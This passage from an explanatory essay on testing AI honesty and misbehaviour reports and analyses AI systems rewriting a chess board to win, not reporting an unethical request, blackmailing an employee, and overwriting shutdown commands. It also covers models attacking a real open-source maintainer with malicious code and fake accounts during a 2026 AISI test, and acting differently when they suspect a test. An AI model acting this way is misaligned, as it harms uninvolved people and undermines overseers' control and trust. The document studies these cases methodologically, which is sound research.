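| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied half as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But in nearly three quarters of cases it either had no consistent belief or didn't give a clear answer. When it had a consistent belief and gave a clear answer, it lied more often than Claude did. When Ren and colleagues excluded the cases in which a model had no belief, the link between computing power and dishonesty became weaker but didn't disappear.

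Later models' honesty scores vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family as Arghal's, and about 45% for Code World Model. Versions of the score differ in whether they count an evasive answer as honest, so figures from different reports aren't always comparable.

A model might score as honest only because it is bad at deceiving. *Lies We Can See* (2026) partially checks this by comparing 12 models' results on the public part of MASK with their performance in a game in which an impostor has to deceive the other players. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high for honesty but were about average as impostors. They apparently could deceive when the game called for it, so inability is a poor explanation for their honesty on MASK. However, winning the game also takes other skills, and the paper presents the comparison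 as exploratory.

MASK measures a model's belief in one conversation and assumes that the model holds the same belief in another, a weakness that the key-and-door experiment avoids. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show that a prompt can change what a model seems to believe. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it maintained this so firmly that they think it believed the claim and wasn't lying. For MASK, Ren and colleagues tried to avoid prompts that would change beliefs about facts, for example by leaving out claims of new evidence.

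The model may also treat the prompt as a request for fiction. One MASK prompt casts it as a Secret Service agent who guards classified material beneath the White House and has to answer to the president about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene in which its character snapped to attention and assured the president that all was well. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, with genuine prompts from software developers as a control. Three of the four judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than the genuine ones. The question itself may have prompted these judgments, so they don't prove that the models treated the prompts as implausible during the test.

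Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, after it had answered under pressure, to step out of its role and say whether its answer had been true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or clearly lies. This supports the claim that the model knew its statements were false, but it doesn't show that the model was lying rather than playing a role, since a novelist also knows that the statements in a novel are false. Asking the model what it believes while it is still in the role would avoid the change of context, but a model that was keeping up a lie would probably lie about its beliefs too.

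## Claims of wrong goals in frontier language models

Researchers have described language models that cheated at a game, kept quiet about a questionable request or interfered with an attempt to shut them down, and some concluded that the model had a goal nobody had given it. That conclusion requires evidence that the model understood its instructions, knew the act was wrong and could have complied. In CoinRun, the corresponding evidence would be that the agent can see the coin and reach it. The MASK benchmark establishes what a model believes before counting a statement as a lie, but many reports of misbehaviour include no comparable check.

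### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people intended. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They take the possibility of scheming seriously but compare the evidence for it with the early evidence that apes could learn language.

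In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have invented a compound, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. Researchers at the time didn't work out how often apt combinations would occur by chance.

Herbert Terrace led the project with Nim Chimpsky, and his video recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One utterance of 16 signs was a string of requests for an orange. Nim may have been signing more or less at random until food arrived.

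Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes and too few control conditions. Many studies in effect compare a model with perfect behaviour. But a model's outputs vary, so it will sometimes behave imperfectly even if it has no hidden goal.

The analogy to Nim is loose in that poor controls made him look more capable than he was, whereas a language model can appear to have a bad goal because observers overestimate its abilities.

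### A strange move and an unreported request

One of the studies that Summerfield and colleagues criticise had language models play chess against Stockfish, a much stronger chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the record of the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the charge of hacking seems warranted for o3. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might just be playing badly.

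Experimenters could establish a baseline by giving the same model the same positions, with no way to alter the game's files and no warning that it is losing, and counting its strange moves. Only strange moves beyond that number would need a special explanation.

Bad play can't explain why the models rewrote the board, but they may have misunderstood what was allowed. They hacked more often when told that they couldn't win by normal play, which a model could take as permission to try something else. A version of the task that explicitly forbids changing the files would test this.

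Another study cast a model as an assistant at an electric-vehicle company and told it to write positive comments in response to a post about the company's research. The model was then told that the company was being audited and asked to report any unethical requests it had received. It did not report the request for comments, which the study called spontaneous deception. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the model may not have considered the request unethical, especially as nobody had told it how the company would use the comments.

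Two extra conditions would separate these explanations fairly well. In one, researchers ask a fresh copy of the model whether the request is unethical. In the other, the company makes a blatantly unethical request, such as forging a safety certificate, before the same audit. A model that reports the forgery but not the comments probably uses a different threshold for unethical requests than the researchers do. If it reports neither, although the fresh copy labels both unethical, concealment becomes much more plausible.

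### When the scenario supplies the goal

A positive control can show that a model is competent without supporting the claim that it has a wrong goal. In research on *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, experimenters told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. The same model answered correctly under ordinary instructions, so it had the knowledge. But Summerfield and colleagues point out that the wrong answers show only that models follow instructions.

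They make a related complaint about an experiment in which a model blackmailed an employee after reading about the employee's affair. The scenario had closed off other ways for the model to achieve its assigned goal. The blackmail is therefore rather like fetching a cube to open a gate, which doesn't show that an agent seeks out cubes.

Anthropic, which ran the blackmail experiment, stated prominently that it took place entirely in controlled simulations and that the company had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. It presented the results as a reason for caution about giving models sensitive information with little human oversight. Missing controls matter less for that purpose, because a single clear case, however contrived, refutes the claim that a model never resorts to blackmail. Claims about how often a model would do so, or about what goals it has, need a comparison with other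 conditions.

### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models maths problems and told them partway through to let the computer shut down. Summerfield and colleagues recount that the models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. The model had been asked to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. When they reran the experiment with instructions that clearly gave the shutdown priority, the models they tested stopped interfering with it. Palisade responded that ambiguity was at most part of the explanation. It tried clearer wording on a wider range of models and found that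 interference generally became less common, but some models still interfered.

The clearer shutdown instruction is a positive control. A model that follows it can recognise a shutdown instruction and leave the script alone, so it doesn't have an overriding drive to stay switched on. A conflict between two equally ranked instructions is a much weaker explanation for why other models still interfered with the script.

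Success with the clearer wording, however, has two possible explanations. Stating a priority removes an ambiguity, but it also makes the instruction more forceful. A model with a mild tendency to finish its work no matter what might obey a forceful instruction but not a gentle one, much as Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it". To separate the two explanations, experimenters could show a fresh copy of the model the *original* wording and ask which instruction takes priority. If it answers that the shutdown does, and the model interferes anyway, ambiguity is unlikely to explain the interference.

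Even if a model interfered with shutdown despite a clear instruction, that wouldn't establish self-preservation, since it might interfere only to finish the problems. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing contradictory instructions with a harmless cover story, such as a choice between two desserts. A closer comparison would be a script that cancels the remaining problems but leaves the model running. If a model blocks that script as often as the shutdown script, self-preservation probably explains little of its behavior.

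### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, AI models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations during a UK AISI test. AISI had set several models a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player breaks into a simulated network to retrieve a piece of secret data. The tests ran with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

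In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The test itself made misconduct more likely. Cyber Daily reported that AISI admitted misconfiguring the tasks, leaving them with no apparent solution and pushing the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI also hadn't told the models to avoid social engineering, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

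Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Whether that description fits depends on what the model believed. It had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, and inventing an identity to fool a character in a game is not dishonest in the usual sense. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI told reporters in August it didn't yet know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

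### Replaying the attack with better information

AISI then investigated what Mythos 5 knew. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes replays that start just before the model submitted the malicious code. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real.

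They let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model, starting from the same summaries, whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet it kept attacking at the same rate. With all 16, it continued in all 25 replays, so the true chance of its stopping was probably below about 11%. ("Continued" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.)

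The researchers then told the model not to attack, in a new section of the summary. It stopped in 22 of 25 replays and attacked in the other three. This is the most useful control in the investigation because it shows that the model could read the summary, understand a prohibition and change course. Inability to stop therefore can't explain most of the attacks in the version with 16 clarifications. One of those clarifications said that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, so the model seems to have responded much more to a direct order than to facts that implied the same thing.

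The separate questions rule out another explanation, that the summary contained too little information for the model to work out that the attack was wrong. This control is stronger for Mythos 5 than for the other models, because its answers changed as clarifications were added and so depended on the evidence. Most of the others said that the attack would harm a real person, however many clarifications they were given. That answer was correct, but a model that always answers such questions cautiously would have given it too. A negative control would be to ask them about a target that really was part of the exercise.

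The result also depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

### Whether the model used what it knew

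As with the maze model that walked into walls, correct answers to separate questions don't show that Mythos 5 was using the same knowledge while it worked. The question directs attention to the maintainer and nothing in the task does, so the model could miss during the task what it notices when asked, like a patient with extinction. Among the models that attacked, the share of attacking runs with any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57%. Models don't write down everything that affects their choices, so they may have noticed the harm in some of the other runs too. But those runs provide little evidence that the model weighed the harm and attacked anyway.

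Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn in the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated. A second model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen and found net evidence for a link between the maintainer and the exercise in only one replay, and evidence against a link in 18. The model's answer at the start may therefore differ from what it would have said when it took its later actions. Some of those actions may have been consistent with its answers at the time, although those answers were wrong.

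AISI's explanation is *motivated reasoning*, in which the model tended towards whatever conclusion allowed it to carry on. When it called the maintainer simulated, it often gave reasons that didn't support that claim. For example, in 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the maintainer being simulated. Less capable Anthropic models gave such reasons less often, so a general lack of reasoning ability is an unlikely cause.

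Another of their experiments fits this explanation less well. They told several models to investigate whether the maintainer was real and report back. Mythos 5 always concluded that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often concluded that the maintainer was real. Since the task was to get the answer right, a simple wish to complete it should have favoured accuracy. Mythos 5 may still have been influenced by the exercise it had been working on, or it may be unusually bad at this kind of judgement. The investigation also took place in a simulation, so it isn't obvious what a sensible model should have concluded.

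Anthropic had run a better test of that ability in September 2026, while studying separate incidents in which its models broke into real systems during exercises. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while asserting in its reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual results from that run without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system, so the same network could interpret the evidence better than it had during the attack. This is good evidence against a simple inability, but the fresh copies also had far less text to process and had not already concluded that the system was simulated. Presenting the same results after a long record of unrelated work would show how much length alone matters.

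Other models in Anthropic's investigation failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. This looks more like a careless mistake about permission than indifference to it. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth, and the first question is whether the model had any working way to stop.

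Anthropic initially said that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It now regrets basing such a strong claim about belief on what the models said. The models answered later questions inconsistently, and Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its reply. The same caution applies to inferring that a model believed a target was real because it said "this would harm a real person".

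Neither investigation found a goal unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic reports no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and AISI thinks the bias probably came from a drive to complete tasks. Mythos 5 seems to have given far too much weight to finishing its work and too little to the people it might harm. AISI suspects that training rewarded this, but it lacks the information about Anthropic's training needed to check.

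### Models that held back

A model that doesn't attack may be well behaved, or it may be unable to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises that tempted models to attack outsiders, and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code. They also looked at the reasoning of models that stopped earlier:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping earlier |
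|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack, and might attack if it were easier. A positive control would test this by removing the obstacles, for instance by giving the model a working account on the software site. Opus 4.8's score may also be too low, because it reached its text limit in 153 of 200 runs.

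Models may also behave well because they suspect a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the exercise might be testing its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra instead stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, but its instructions still put the targets out of scope.

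AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer Claude models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation. AISI says its own results can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require exercises that the newer models don't recognise as tests of alignment, and experimenters would have to check this by asking the models afterwards, as AISI did. When asked, even Mythos 5 identified the purpose 45% of the time.
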